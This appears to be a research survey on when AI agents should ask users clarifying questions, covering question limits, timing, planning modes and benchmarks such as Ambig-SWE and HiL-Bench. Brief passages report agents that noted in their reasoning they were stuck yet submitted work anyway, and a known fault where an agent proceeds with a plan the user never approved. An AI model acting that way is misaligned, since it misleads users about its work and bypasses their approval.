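Telling the agent to ask only when necessary, and briefly, had a much weaker effect than setting a limit. It reduced the burden on users by 16% and lowered reward by 2.4 points. Stating a limit can even encourage questions. In online shopping, where agents asked only 1.3 questions per task when unrestricted, a limit of three increased the burden by 10%.

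Limiting the number of questions also helped less when the user held many separate facts. In a research task, the simulated user remembered between 2 and 20 clues about the item to be found and generally revealed one per question. Limits of one to eight questions reduced the user's burden by only 16% on average and lowered reward by 3.1 points.

### Checking a question against earlier answers

A limit leaves the agent free to waste its questions. Memory-guided review tries to prevent this by having the same model check each question before the user sees it. The check has access to:

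- everything the user has said so far, word for word
- a running summary of the task, including what the tools have found
- recent messages and tool results
- the number of questions left

The model then approves the question, replaces it with a better one, or blocks it because the answer is already known or the agent can look it up. Keeping the user's words separate from the tool results helps prevent mistaking an available option for what the user wants, such as assuming that the user wants to exchange their shirt for a larger size because the agent found one available.

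The table compares the full method with versions that remember less, with results averaged over the three limits. The last column adjusts reward for how much each version asks, since an agent that asks less is expected to earn less.

| Version | Cost in units | Average value of questions (v) | Reward at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit only | 2.06 | 6.9 | – |
| Review without memory | 1.92 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
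| Review with the summary only | 1.85 | 7.1 | +0.1 |
| Review with the summary and the user's words | 1.80 | 7.2 | +0.2 |

The full method lowered the burden on users by 13% and removed 20% of the questions with a v of 4 or less, but only 5% of those with a v of 8 or more. Without memory, the review removed good and bad questions at similar rates. The differences in reward are small, and none in the table is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The benefit is limited to fewer pointless questions, and the method adds about 1.8 model calls and 8 seconds per task.

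Memory matters because the user's earlier answer may no longer be among the recent messages. In the telecom tasks, GPT-6 Astra often asked again about the user's phone line. The rate of these repeats was 36% when the review had no memory, 18% when the review could read more of the recent conversation, and 1% when the review had a permanent record of the user's answers.

The review also blocked questions it should have allowed. In online shopping, it treated the options on a product page as the shopper's preferences, although a list of waist sizes doesn't show which size the shopper needs. As a result, shoppers disclosed only 22.6% of their unstated requirements, compared with 28.3% under the limit alone and 31.1% with unlimited questions.

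The average v doesn't show this problem because it covers only the questions the agent asked. A revised rule required the review to give a specific reason for each block, such as the user's earlier answer. With three GPT models, this rule raised the reward in online shopping from 40.0 to 45.2. It seemed to lower the reward in retail during development, so the right amount of strictness may depend on the task.

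### Why the value-of-information rule did badly

*Ask Less, Ask Better* also tests a rule adapted from Dong and colleagues' value-of-information (VoI) method. Both weigh several interpretations and predict the user's replies, but the adapted rule asks the best question if the answer is predicted to raise the leading interpretation's probability by more than 0.27 on average.

This raised the cost by 4% and lowered reward by 2.0 points compared with unrestricted asking. The rule scored questions by how much their answers would reveal about the user's needs, not how much they would improve the result, so it could favour a question whose answer made no difference to the task. It was also easy to satisfy, since 82% of the best questions passed the threshold in a sample of its decisions. In the retail, airline and telecom tasks, the system sent a rejected question to the user anyway after two failed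 revisions.

A stricter version addressed the last problem by refusing rejected questions and had the same limits as the other agents. With three GPT models, it asked about as many questions as an agent that had only a limit, but its questions scored 0.9 points lower on the ten-point scale for v. At equal cost, its reward was 4.6 points lower. These results are evidence against using uncertainty about the user as a substitute for value, but not against VoI as Dong and colleagues defined it, because neither version estimated a question's effect on the task.

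### Differences between models and users

Models differ greatly in how much they gain from the attention they use. The table gives averages over the four domains.

| Model | Reward gained by asking | Cost in units | Points per unit | Points per unit, limit of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0 | 2.95 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | 29.7 | 4.08 | 7.3 | 9.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.6 | 4.49 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
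| GPT-5.4 | 12.8 | 4.29 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.1 | 1.82 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 14.5 | 7.75 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.9 | 6.72 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.5 | 3.31 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

Asking more often didn't reliably bring a larger gain. In the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Models that did well without questions weren't necessarily good at asking them. Grok 4.3 had the second-highest reward when it couldn't ask, but ranks sixth for how well it asks. If each unit of burden on the user counts as much as three points of reward, the three most efficient models do best with a limit of two or three questions, and the other five do best with one. A developer who applies the same limit to every model would therefore restrict the most efficient models too much.

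The harm from limiting questions also depends on how much information the user volunteers. In a smaller test on 60 retail, airline and telecom tasks, GPT-6 Astra served either the reserved user described above or one that followed the benchmarks' original, less restrictive instructions. With the reserved user, a limit of one question cut the model's reward from 78.3 to 58.3. With the other user, the same limit cut it only from 88.3 to 85.8.

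The effect of memory-guided review depended even more on the simulated user. Under the one-question limit, it raised GPT-6 Astra's reward by 11.7 points with the reserved user and lowered it by 2.5 points with the other user. A developer who tests with only one kind of simulated user could easily choose the wrong limit or review method for real users, who may be more or less forthcoming than either simulated user.

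## When to ask in a long task, and when to search or assume instead

An agent that limits how many questions it asks still has to decide when to ask them and, in a long task, what to do until it has an answer.

### Why an answer loses value

Gulati and colleagues relate the value of an answer to the agent's commitment, the share of its actions that already depend on the missing fact:

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t))

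VoI(t) is the value of an answer that arrives at time t, VoI(0) is its value at the start, and C(t) is the commitment, from 0 to 1. Suppose a quarterly report takes 40 actions, and the agent has taken 30 that depend on which quarters the user meant. The commitment is 0.75, so the answer has at most a quarter of its original value. It may have less, because the agent also has to undo the wrong work.

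This bound is an unproven assumption about how tasks work. It treats every dependent action as unrecoverable, although an agent can sometimes correct one date formula and rerun the rest. Gulati and colleagues define commitment as a share of the actions taken so far. Read literally, this definition gives an agent whose every action depends on the goal a commitment of 1 after its first step. The example instead uses the share of the whole task, which produces the gradual decline that the argument depends on.

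LHAW distinguishes four kinds of missing information: goals, context, inputs and constraints. Clarifying goals and context should lose value fastest as a task proceeds, because they shape every later action. Inputs affect only the steps that use the data, and the agent may find them by exploring. The agent may not discover a constraint until it breaks it, and applying the constraint late can do damage. In one office task, agents learned halfway through that all figures had to be in thousands, so they rescaled their finished reports and sometimes introduced rounding errors.

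### Supplying the answer at different points

To test these predictions, Gulati and colleagues took 84 of LHAW's shortened requests and supplied the missing fact partway through the task. The agents could not ask questions, and the fact came in a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message came once the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model needed with the full request. Other runs used the full request or never supplied the fact. There were 6,048 runs in total. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all the tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only those from MCP-Atlas.

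In the table, a case is one request attempted by one model, and it succeeds if at least one of its three runs succeeds. Each cell after the number of cases gives the share of cases that succeeded.

| Benchmark and missing fact | Cases | Full request | Supplied at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
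| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 23 | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 65 | 20% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 50 | 29% | 23% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 21% | 19% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
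| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

The clearest result is for goals on MCP-Atlas. Giving the model the missing goal 10% of the way through a task helped almost as much as giving it at the start, but giving it at 70% didn't help. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet, and all three models chose JSON. When they learned halfway through that the user wanted CSV, two of them had to discard three to five actions. At 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

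These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point came at the first or second action. The result supports settling the goal before starting work, but it doesn't show that an agent on a 100-action task can safely wait until the tenth action to ask.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that input information stays useful until about halfway through a task. On MCP-Atlas it stayed above the baseline that long, but only by three percentage points, or about one case in 28, and most of the benefit was gone 30% of the way through. The benefit of input information declined more gradually than that of goal information, partly because it was smaller to begin with.

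Gulati and colleagues also state in their abstract that any answer after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than no answer, but their figures contradict this. On SWE-Bench Pro, every kind of information in the table still helped when given 90% of the way through the task, and learning the goal late raised success from 46% to 71%. On MCP-Atlas, agents that received input information late succeeded less often than agents that never received it, at 25% against 33%, but that is a difference of about two cases. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found a significant benefit only for goals and constraints whose absence made the task fail, and only up to 30% of the way through.

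Answers may stay useful for longer in software repair because an agent can rewrite code it has already written. The test's design may also explain part of the result, since some repairs took a single action on average, so all five messages arrived at the same point, including those meant to be late. A separate message may also be more noticeable than the same words inside a long request, which would explain why supplying goals and inputs at 10% worked better than giving the full request.

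Agents that got answers later had also wasted more work. Gulati and colleagues measured this waste as the share of actions before the answer that did not appear in runs with the full request. On TheAgentCompany, that share rose from zero at the 10% point to 22% at the 90% point, and on MCP-Atlas it rose from 38% to 53%. These figures probably overstate the waste, because they can count useful steps as wasted. For example, an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records may learn something useful by listing all the tables, which an agent given the full request would skip.

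### When models chose to ask

In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues gave three models a tool for questioning a simulated user and let the models decide when to use it. Each model completed 100 sessions on office tasks from TheAgentCompany.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question | Successful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% | 11% |
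| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | Not given |

The models were told that the task might lack critical information and that they should use the tool, so their questions were at least partly prompted. Even so, 72% of first questions came between a quarter and halfway through the task.

Gulati and colleagues consider this far too late to ask about goals. But the best evidence for an early deadline comes from MCP-Atlas, while the models asked their questions on office tasks, where supplying the goal made no clear difference at any point. Agents completed only 20% of those cases even with the full request. The models may well have asked too late, but these results can't show that the delay did harm. Some of the delay may also have been useful, if the agents spent it looking for the answer themselves.

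### How many searches to try first

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* models that choice mathematically. In the model, an agent needs a fact that may or may not be in the records. In each period it can search, do work that doesn't depend on the fact, or wait. It can also send the user a question, which stays open until the user answers or the agent withdraws it.

Let p be the probability that the records contain the fact, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

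q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

Each failure makes it more likely that the fact isn't there, so q falls. Now suppose the agent has finished all its other work and has already sent its question. Another search is worthwhile while the user is unavailable if

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

Here c is the cost of a search, η the cost of the user's time in answering, w the cost of each period of delay, and a the probability that the user is available in any period. A successful search saves the user from having to answer and avoids an average wait of 1/a periods.

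In the paper's example, p = 0.6, α = 0.5, a = 0.5, c = 0.1, and both η and w are 1. A successful search therefore saves 1 + 1/0.5 = 3.

| Failed searches | Chance that the next succeeds | Expected saving | Search again while waiting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.90 | Yes |
| 1 | 21% | 0.64 | Yes |
| 2 | 14% | 0.41 | Yes |
| 3 | 8% | 0.24 | Yes |
| 4 | 4% | 0.13 | Yes |
| 5 | 2% | 0.07 | No |

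The best time to ask depends on a further penalty for interrupting the user, which applies when the question appears. If that penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately and keep searching while it waits. At 3, it should ask after one failed search, and at 8, after three. A successful search can prevent the interruption only if it finishes before the question appears.

An agent can have reason to ask sooner when it has other work to do. Suppose it is choosing a supplier and doesn't know the longest delivery time its manager will accept. If it has already compared prices, it may as well look for the answer in old orders before asking. If it hasn't, it can send the question and compare prices while it waits, whereas searching the orders first would delay the comparison. In one worked case, adding one unit of other work changes the best first move from searching to asking, and raises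 from 50% to 75% the chance that the manager has to answer. So an agent that asks more often isn't necessarily making worse use of the user's attention.

The thresholds depend on probabilities that a developer would have to estimate, and p varies greatly with the kind of fact. In the earlier airline example, p is close to 1 for the ticket number and close to 0 for what the customer means by "later".

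### Several agents and one person

When several agents share a user, the user's answer to one delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* gives an example with three agents that each have only a missing fact left to find. Task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and a search has a 75% chance of finding its fact. Task B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance of finding its fact by search. Task C has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the user knows the answer. The table gives the expected total cost of each choice.

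| Open tasks | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B, the user should answer the urgent question first, though the advantage is tiny. When C joins them, the user should start with B, because agent A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which leaves the user free for C.

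The paper's method estimates these effects from pairs of tasks. When two agents need the user and neither can find its answer or do anything else, one must wait an extra 1/a periods, where a is the fraction of the time the user is available. The penalty for sharing the user is therefore the smaller of the two agents' delay penalties per period, divided by a. If those delay penalties are 4 and 1 and the user is available half the time, the penalty for sharing is 1/0.5 = 2. The method adds up these penalties for every pair before choosing what each agent does next.

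In simulations, this saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48, compared with a version that ignored the other agents. In a further test, GPT-6.1 Sol carried out sets of four purchasing tasks while a script played the user. When searches were expensive, the method saved 11.2% on average if the user was available in only a quarter of periods, though the saving varied widely over the ten sets. It saved nothing if the user was always available. Most people who run two or three agents and answer promptly would probably gain little from such a scheduler.

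The model also omits the important option of acting on a guess. Its agents have to find the fact or get an answer before they can finish.

### Stating an assumption and carrying on

If an agent states its guess and carries on, the amount of work lost to a wrong guess depends on when the user reads it. As an invented example, suppose the agent writing the quarterly report is 80% sure that the user means calendar quarters and has 36 actions left that depend on that guess. A reply from the user takes as long as ten actions.

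| What the agent does | Average loss, in actions |
|---|---|
| Stops until the user replies | 10 |
| States the assumption in the finished report | 0.2 × 36 = 7.2 |
| States the assumption now, asks the user to confirm it, and carries on | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |

Asking while carrying on is best here, and the agent can reduce the loss further by starting with steps that don't depend on the answer. But the question still interrupts the user, and this approach works only if the agent can undo its actions. Stating an assumption at the end of a report doesn't interrupt the user, but like other ways of correcting mistakes after acting, it depends on the user noticing the mistake.

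The deep research agents that Wen and colleagues tested usually neither asked a clarifying question nor stated an assumption. Their instructions included no warning that a query might be incomplete. The vaguest queries lacked a clear scope, precise terms and stated preferences. A language model scored the reports from 0 to 1 against what the complete query asked for.

| Test set and agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | No sign of noticing | Score, complete → vague |
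|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA, DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | 0.79 → 0.29 |
| ResearchQA, GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | 0.61 → 0.22 |
| ResearchQA, Tongyi | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 0.84 → 0.33 |
| ScholarQA-Bench, DR Tulu | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% | 0.48 → 0.31 |
| ScholarQA-Bench, GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% | 0.52 → 0.38 |
| ScholarQA-Bench, Tongyi | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% | 0.44 → 0.21 |
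| DeepResearch Bench, DR Tulu | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% | 0.46 → 0.26 |
| DeepResearch Bench, GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% | 0.39 → 0.21 |
| DeepResearch Bench, Tongyi | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% | 0.43 → 0.26 |

The vague queries lowered scores by 26% to 65%. Leaving out the scope or the precise terms usually lowered scores more than leaving out the preferences. GPT-5.4 asked questions most often, and nobody answered them, so some of its drop in score may come from reports it never wrote.

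The reports gave little indication that anything was wrong, since a report on the wrong condition could still have sound citations. For DR Tulu and GPT-5.4, the share of citations that supported their claims didn't change significantly. One complete query was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

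More searching didn't recover the missing details. The records of medical research can't show which operation a particular user had in mind. When the queries were vaguest, the agents switched topics more often and narrowed their searches less. They also used more search terms that appeared in neither the query nor the documents they had found, which suggests they were drawing on their training.

A stated assumption would at least have shown the user where the report went wrong. When a query about one species of fungus used only the words "a fungus", DR Tulu wrote that it would cover two other kinds. Its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25, but the user could see the mistake from that one sentence. Reports with stated assumptions often lost more quality than the others, as noted earlier, but the scores don't measure how easy a mistake is to spot.

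### Planning modes

Many coding tools now have a planning mode, in which the agent studies the project and proposes a plan before it changes anything. The agent can look for answers by reading files, which leaves nothing to undo. The plan also shows the user the agent's assumptions before the agent acts on them.

The tools differ in the details:

- **Claude Code:** According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, plan mode lets the agent read files and run commands to explore. In most sessions it blocks edits until the user approves the plan. The user can also rewrite the plan in a text editor or send the agent back to planning.
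- **Cursor:** Cursor's *Plan Mode* has the agent ask clarifying questions, research the code and write a plan for the user to edit. Cursor recommends this for unclear requirements and changes to many files, but not for quick or familiar jobs.
- **Codex:** OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes a mode that gathers context and asks questions before implementation. It also suggests that users with only a rough idea tell Codex to interview them and challenge their assumptions.
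- **Gemini CLI:** Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026), in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, describe a read-only mode that asks about the user's goals before it proposes a strategy.

The developers justify these modes by the time it takes to undo work. JetBrains, which makes a coding agent called Junie, says that changing a plan is much faster than reverting code. Cursor advises users whose agent has built the wrong thing to revert the changes, make the plan more specific and run it again, and says this is often faster than fixing the result through further prompts. These claims are consistent with the timing experiment, but none of this documentation includes figures for how often planning prevents a mistake or how long users spend reading plans.

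Outside planning, the default settings may discourage questions. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent act without routinely asking for permission, while a second model checks its actions for danger. Anthropic says the mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt or saved instructions rely on them. In recent versions, auto mode is the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. The safety check can block the deletion of existing files, but it is unlikely to stop a harmless report about the wrong quarters. Users who want the agent to ask about such details may have to choose plan mode or request questions explicitly.

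A plan also can't cover a gap that appears only after the agent starts editing. According to Cursor's *Subagents, Skills, and Image Generation*, its agents have been able since version 2.4 to ask a question in any conversation and keep reading, editing and running commands until the answer arrives. That resembles the least burdensome option in the quarterly-report example, as long as someone replies. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Wait for Plan mode acceptance by user before continuing* acknowledges a known fault in which the agent carries on when a planning prompt times out. A user who was away may then return to find that the agent has started on a plan they never approved.

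## Whether agents make good use of the answers

An answer helps only if the agent adjusts its work to match. On ClarifyCodeBench, GPT-5 solved fewer of the incomplete problems than of the complete ones, even though it could ask questions. The score doesn't show whether GPT-5 failed to notice the missing information, asked about something else, or received the right answer and misapplied it.

Noticing, asking and using are separate skills, and a failure in any of them can spoil the task. Suppose an agent notices 80% of gaps, asks the right question about 80% of those, and correctly applies 80% of the answers. It then closes only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of the gaps. An experiment can isolate each skill by taking care of the others:

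| Skill | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Noticing the gap | Mix vague and complete requests, and count which ones prompt a question |
| Asking for the right fact | Make the agent ask, and compare the replies with what was missing |
| Using the answer | Supply the fact during the task, and compare the result with having it from the start |

### Vague software issues

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied all three skills on software repairs, using the 500 GitHub issues of SWE-bench Verified, which human reviewers had judged clear enough to solve. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a short summary that described the general problem but left out the details an agent would need to fix it. For example, one summary says that a method fails when given bytes, but doesn't name the method.

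They compared three conditions:

- **Full:** the agent gets the original issue and the developers' comments on it, and cannot ask questions.
- **Hidden:** the agent gets only the summary, and cannot ask questions.
- **Interaction:** the agent gets the summary and can question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o. The user has the original issue, the comments and a list of the files that need changing.

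In the main test, the Interaction prompt said that details were missing and told the agent to ask for them in at most three exchanges. The agent therefore didn't have to notice the missing details on its own.

| Model | Questions per issue | Issues resolved after asking | Share of its Full result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Coder | 6.0 | 46% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0 | 41.8% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3.8 | 39.6% | About 80% |
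| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3.5 | 26.8% | About 80% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 4.6 | About 7% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.6 | About 5% | 54% |

Every model resolved significantly more issues in Interaction than in Hidden, and significantly fewer than in Full. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 74%" compares Interaction with Hidden, which both use the vague issue. That figure is the relative gain for the model that improved most. For example, a rise from 20% of issues resolved to nearly 35% would be a 74% improvement.

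The last column of the table is also easy to misread. An agent that resolves 25% of issues in Hidden, 40% in Interaction and 50% in Full has reached 80% of its Full result but closed only 60% of the gap between Hidden and Full.

Better questions don't fully explain the differences between models. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 got almost the same amount of new information from the user, but Sonnet resolved far more issues. Vijayvargiya and colleagues infer that models differ in how well they use answers. Yet each model reached about 80% of its own Full result, so Haiku may have resolved fewer issues because it is weaker at coding.

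Qwen 3 Coder sometimes wasted effort by asking which files to change, receiving the answer, and then searching the code for the same files anyway. It resolved 40% of the issues where it had obtained the file locations and 48% of the others. Sonnet 3.5 resolved 60% with the locations and 38% without. The models chose when to ask for locations, so the two groups of issues may differ in difficulty.

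Sonnet 4 was much better than Sonnet 3.5 when given the full issue, but only slightly better after asking clarifying questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that training may not prepare more capable models to use answers. In Edwards and Schuster's newer work on a two-agent system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved almost as many of the vague issues as it did with full specifications, which weakens that concern.

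### Telling vague issues from complete ones

To test whether agents notice missing details, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave each agent either the full issue or the summary, and made questions optional. They told agents to ask if anything was unclear (the neutral prompt), to check carefully for missing details first (moderate), or that success depended on having all the relevant details (strong). The first figure in each pair is the share of vague issues that prompted a question, and the second is the share of complete issues that did.

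| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Only the two Sonnet models distinguished vague issues from complete ones well, and each did best with a different prompt. The strong prompt made Sonnet 4 more accurate, but it made Sonnet 3.5 ask about more of the complete issues without catching more of the vague ones. Qwen 3 Coder resolved the most issues when it was required to ask questions, but it never asked any when asking was optional. A developer who saw only the results with required questions might choose it for vague requests and get no questions.

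The test counted only questions in the agent's first three turns, so it could unfairly penalize an agent that read the code before asking. It was also too easy, because the summaries looked very different from full issues. Naturally vague issues contain more code, error messages and links, which could make missing details harder to notice.

### Gaps that appear during the work

The gaps in Ambig-SWE are in the request from the start. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) placed many of the gaps where an agent would find them only by working on the task. They built three to five gaps, or "blockers", into each of 150 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 database questions from BIRD. One question is about the number of "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick". Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are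 contradictions.

An agent shouldn't be able to guess the answers or find them in its files. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that reference models almost never solved without asking, and that at least one model could usually solve when given all the answers. The agent asks questions through a tool run by another model, Llama 3.3 70B. The tool returns the stored answer if the question targets a blocker, and "irrelevant question" otherwise.

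To check that agents had to explore, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions without access to the databases. The share of blockers it resolved fell from 61% to 11%.

Their measure, Ask-F1, penalises both needless questions and missed blockers. Precision is the share of questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers the agent resolves:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

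Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker. Recall is 80%, but precision is 8%, so the score is 14.5%. An agent that resolved the same four blockers with five questions would score 80%.

Ask-F1 doesn't weight missed details by their consequences, so one that ruins a database counts the same as one that spoils a label. It also counts a sensible question about something the annotators didn't list as needless.

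In the table, a task counts as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds.

| Task and model | Solved with all answers supplied | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
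| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Trinh and colleagues conclude that agents lack the judgement to know when to ask. The agents' low recall supports this, but the scoring magnifies the effect of missed questions, because one unresolved blocker fails the task. If an agent had an independent 60% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it would resolve all four in only 13% of runs. Given three runs per task, it would resolve all four at least once on 34% of tasks. Opus 4.6's 39% on the database questions is close to that, which suggests it used most of the answers it received and failed mainly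 because it didn't ask for the rest.

Agents didn't always ask a question when they noticed they were missing information. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures. In 45% of one class of Opus 4.6's failures, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. The GPT models more often worked confidently from a wrong belief.

### Newer models and other tools

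Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, as of 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 77.3%, GPT-6 Astra 65.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 59.0%. These scores appear to be the share of tasks solved in at least one of three runs. Opus 4.6 scores 38.3%, compared with an average of 24% in the paper, so the test conditions may have changed. But Fable 5.2 scores twice as high as Opus 4.6 on the same leaderboard. The scores don't show which of the three skills improved.

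The leaderboard's instructions tell agents that a knowledgeable person is available, and nearly all the agents run in the same harness. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding tools instead. With default settings, Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 7% of tasks, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%. Custom instructions and an extra tool for asking questions raised these figures to 53% and 15%.

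Codex and Claude Code responded to different instructions. Codex asked an average of 4.7 questions, up from 0.5, when told that it must ask or fail. Claude Code improved more when the instructions forbade it to infer answers from existing code. That rule suits a benchmark whose files never contain the answers, but it would lead to needless questions in an ordinary project, where the files often do.

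### Details that arrive in pieces

Even an agent that asks good questions may receive the answers over several messages, and language models often do worse with information spread out this way than with one complete request. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight and gives the numbers later.

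"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six kinds of task. When each instruction was reworded as smaller pieces and given over several messages, scores were on average 39% lower than with the complete instruction. GPT-4.1's score fell from 97% to 73% on Python code and from 93% to 46% on database queries. When the pieces arrived together as a list in one message, the models kept 95% of their original score, so the change of wording explains little of the loss.

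The models had a fair chance to ask clarifying questions. In a later version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain that the simulated user could answer with the matching detail. Models also received credit for their best attempt at any point in the conversation.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared the 90th percentile of the scores, representing a good run, with the 10th, representing a bad one. The 90th percentile fell by only 16%, but the gap between the two more than doubled, to about 50 points.

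Newer models show smaller losses. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward and found a loss of 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same six kinds of task and found losses of 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16 for Grok 4.5, 19 for GPT-4o, 21 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22 for Qwen3-14B.

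In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) held back details of the request until two later points in the conversation. Each pair below gives the score with the complete request, then the score when the details came late.

| Task | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 98% → 97% | 99% → 96% |
| Database queries | 72% → 72% | 80% → 76% |
| Search | 49% → 45% | 65% → 46% |
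| Software repair | 72% → 50% | 86% → 80% |

In this test, the loss has almost disappeared for short problems but is still large in some longer tasks, where the agent can do a lot of work before the next detail arrives. The software test had only 50 tasks, so GPT-5.5's drop there is three tasks.

### Why late details help less

Laban and colleagues propose four causes. Models answer too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and rely too much on those early answers. They also give more weight to the first and last messages than to those in between, and they write long replies that introduce further assumptions. In the snowball problem, a model given only the rate and the target might answer three hours. The user then mentions the melting, which cuts Jay's gain to 12 snowballs an hour, so the correct answer is five hours. A model that adjusts its first answer instead of solving the problem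 again can easily get this wrong.

Repeating the details only partly restores performance. GPT-4o scored 59% when the details arrived in pieces, 77% when a final message repeated them all, and 93% with the complete instruction. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the remaining loss probably came from the earlier conversation.

Li and colleagues tested whether the model's own earlier replies cause the loss in scores. They took 2,973 finished conversations, replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, about a seventh of the typical loss. They rose by 22 points on tasks where the model had to write commands for other software, but fell by 13 points on Python code, perhaps because the earlier drafts contained useful work.

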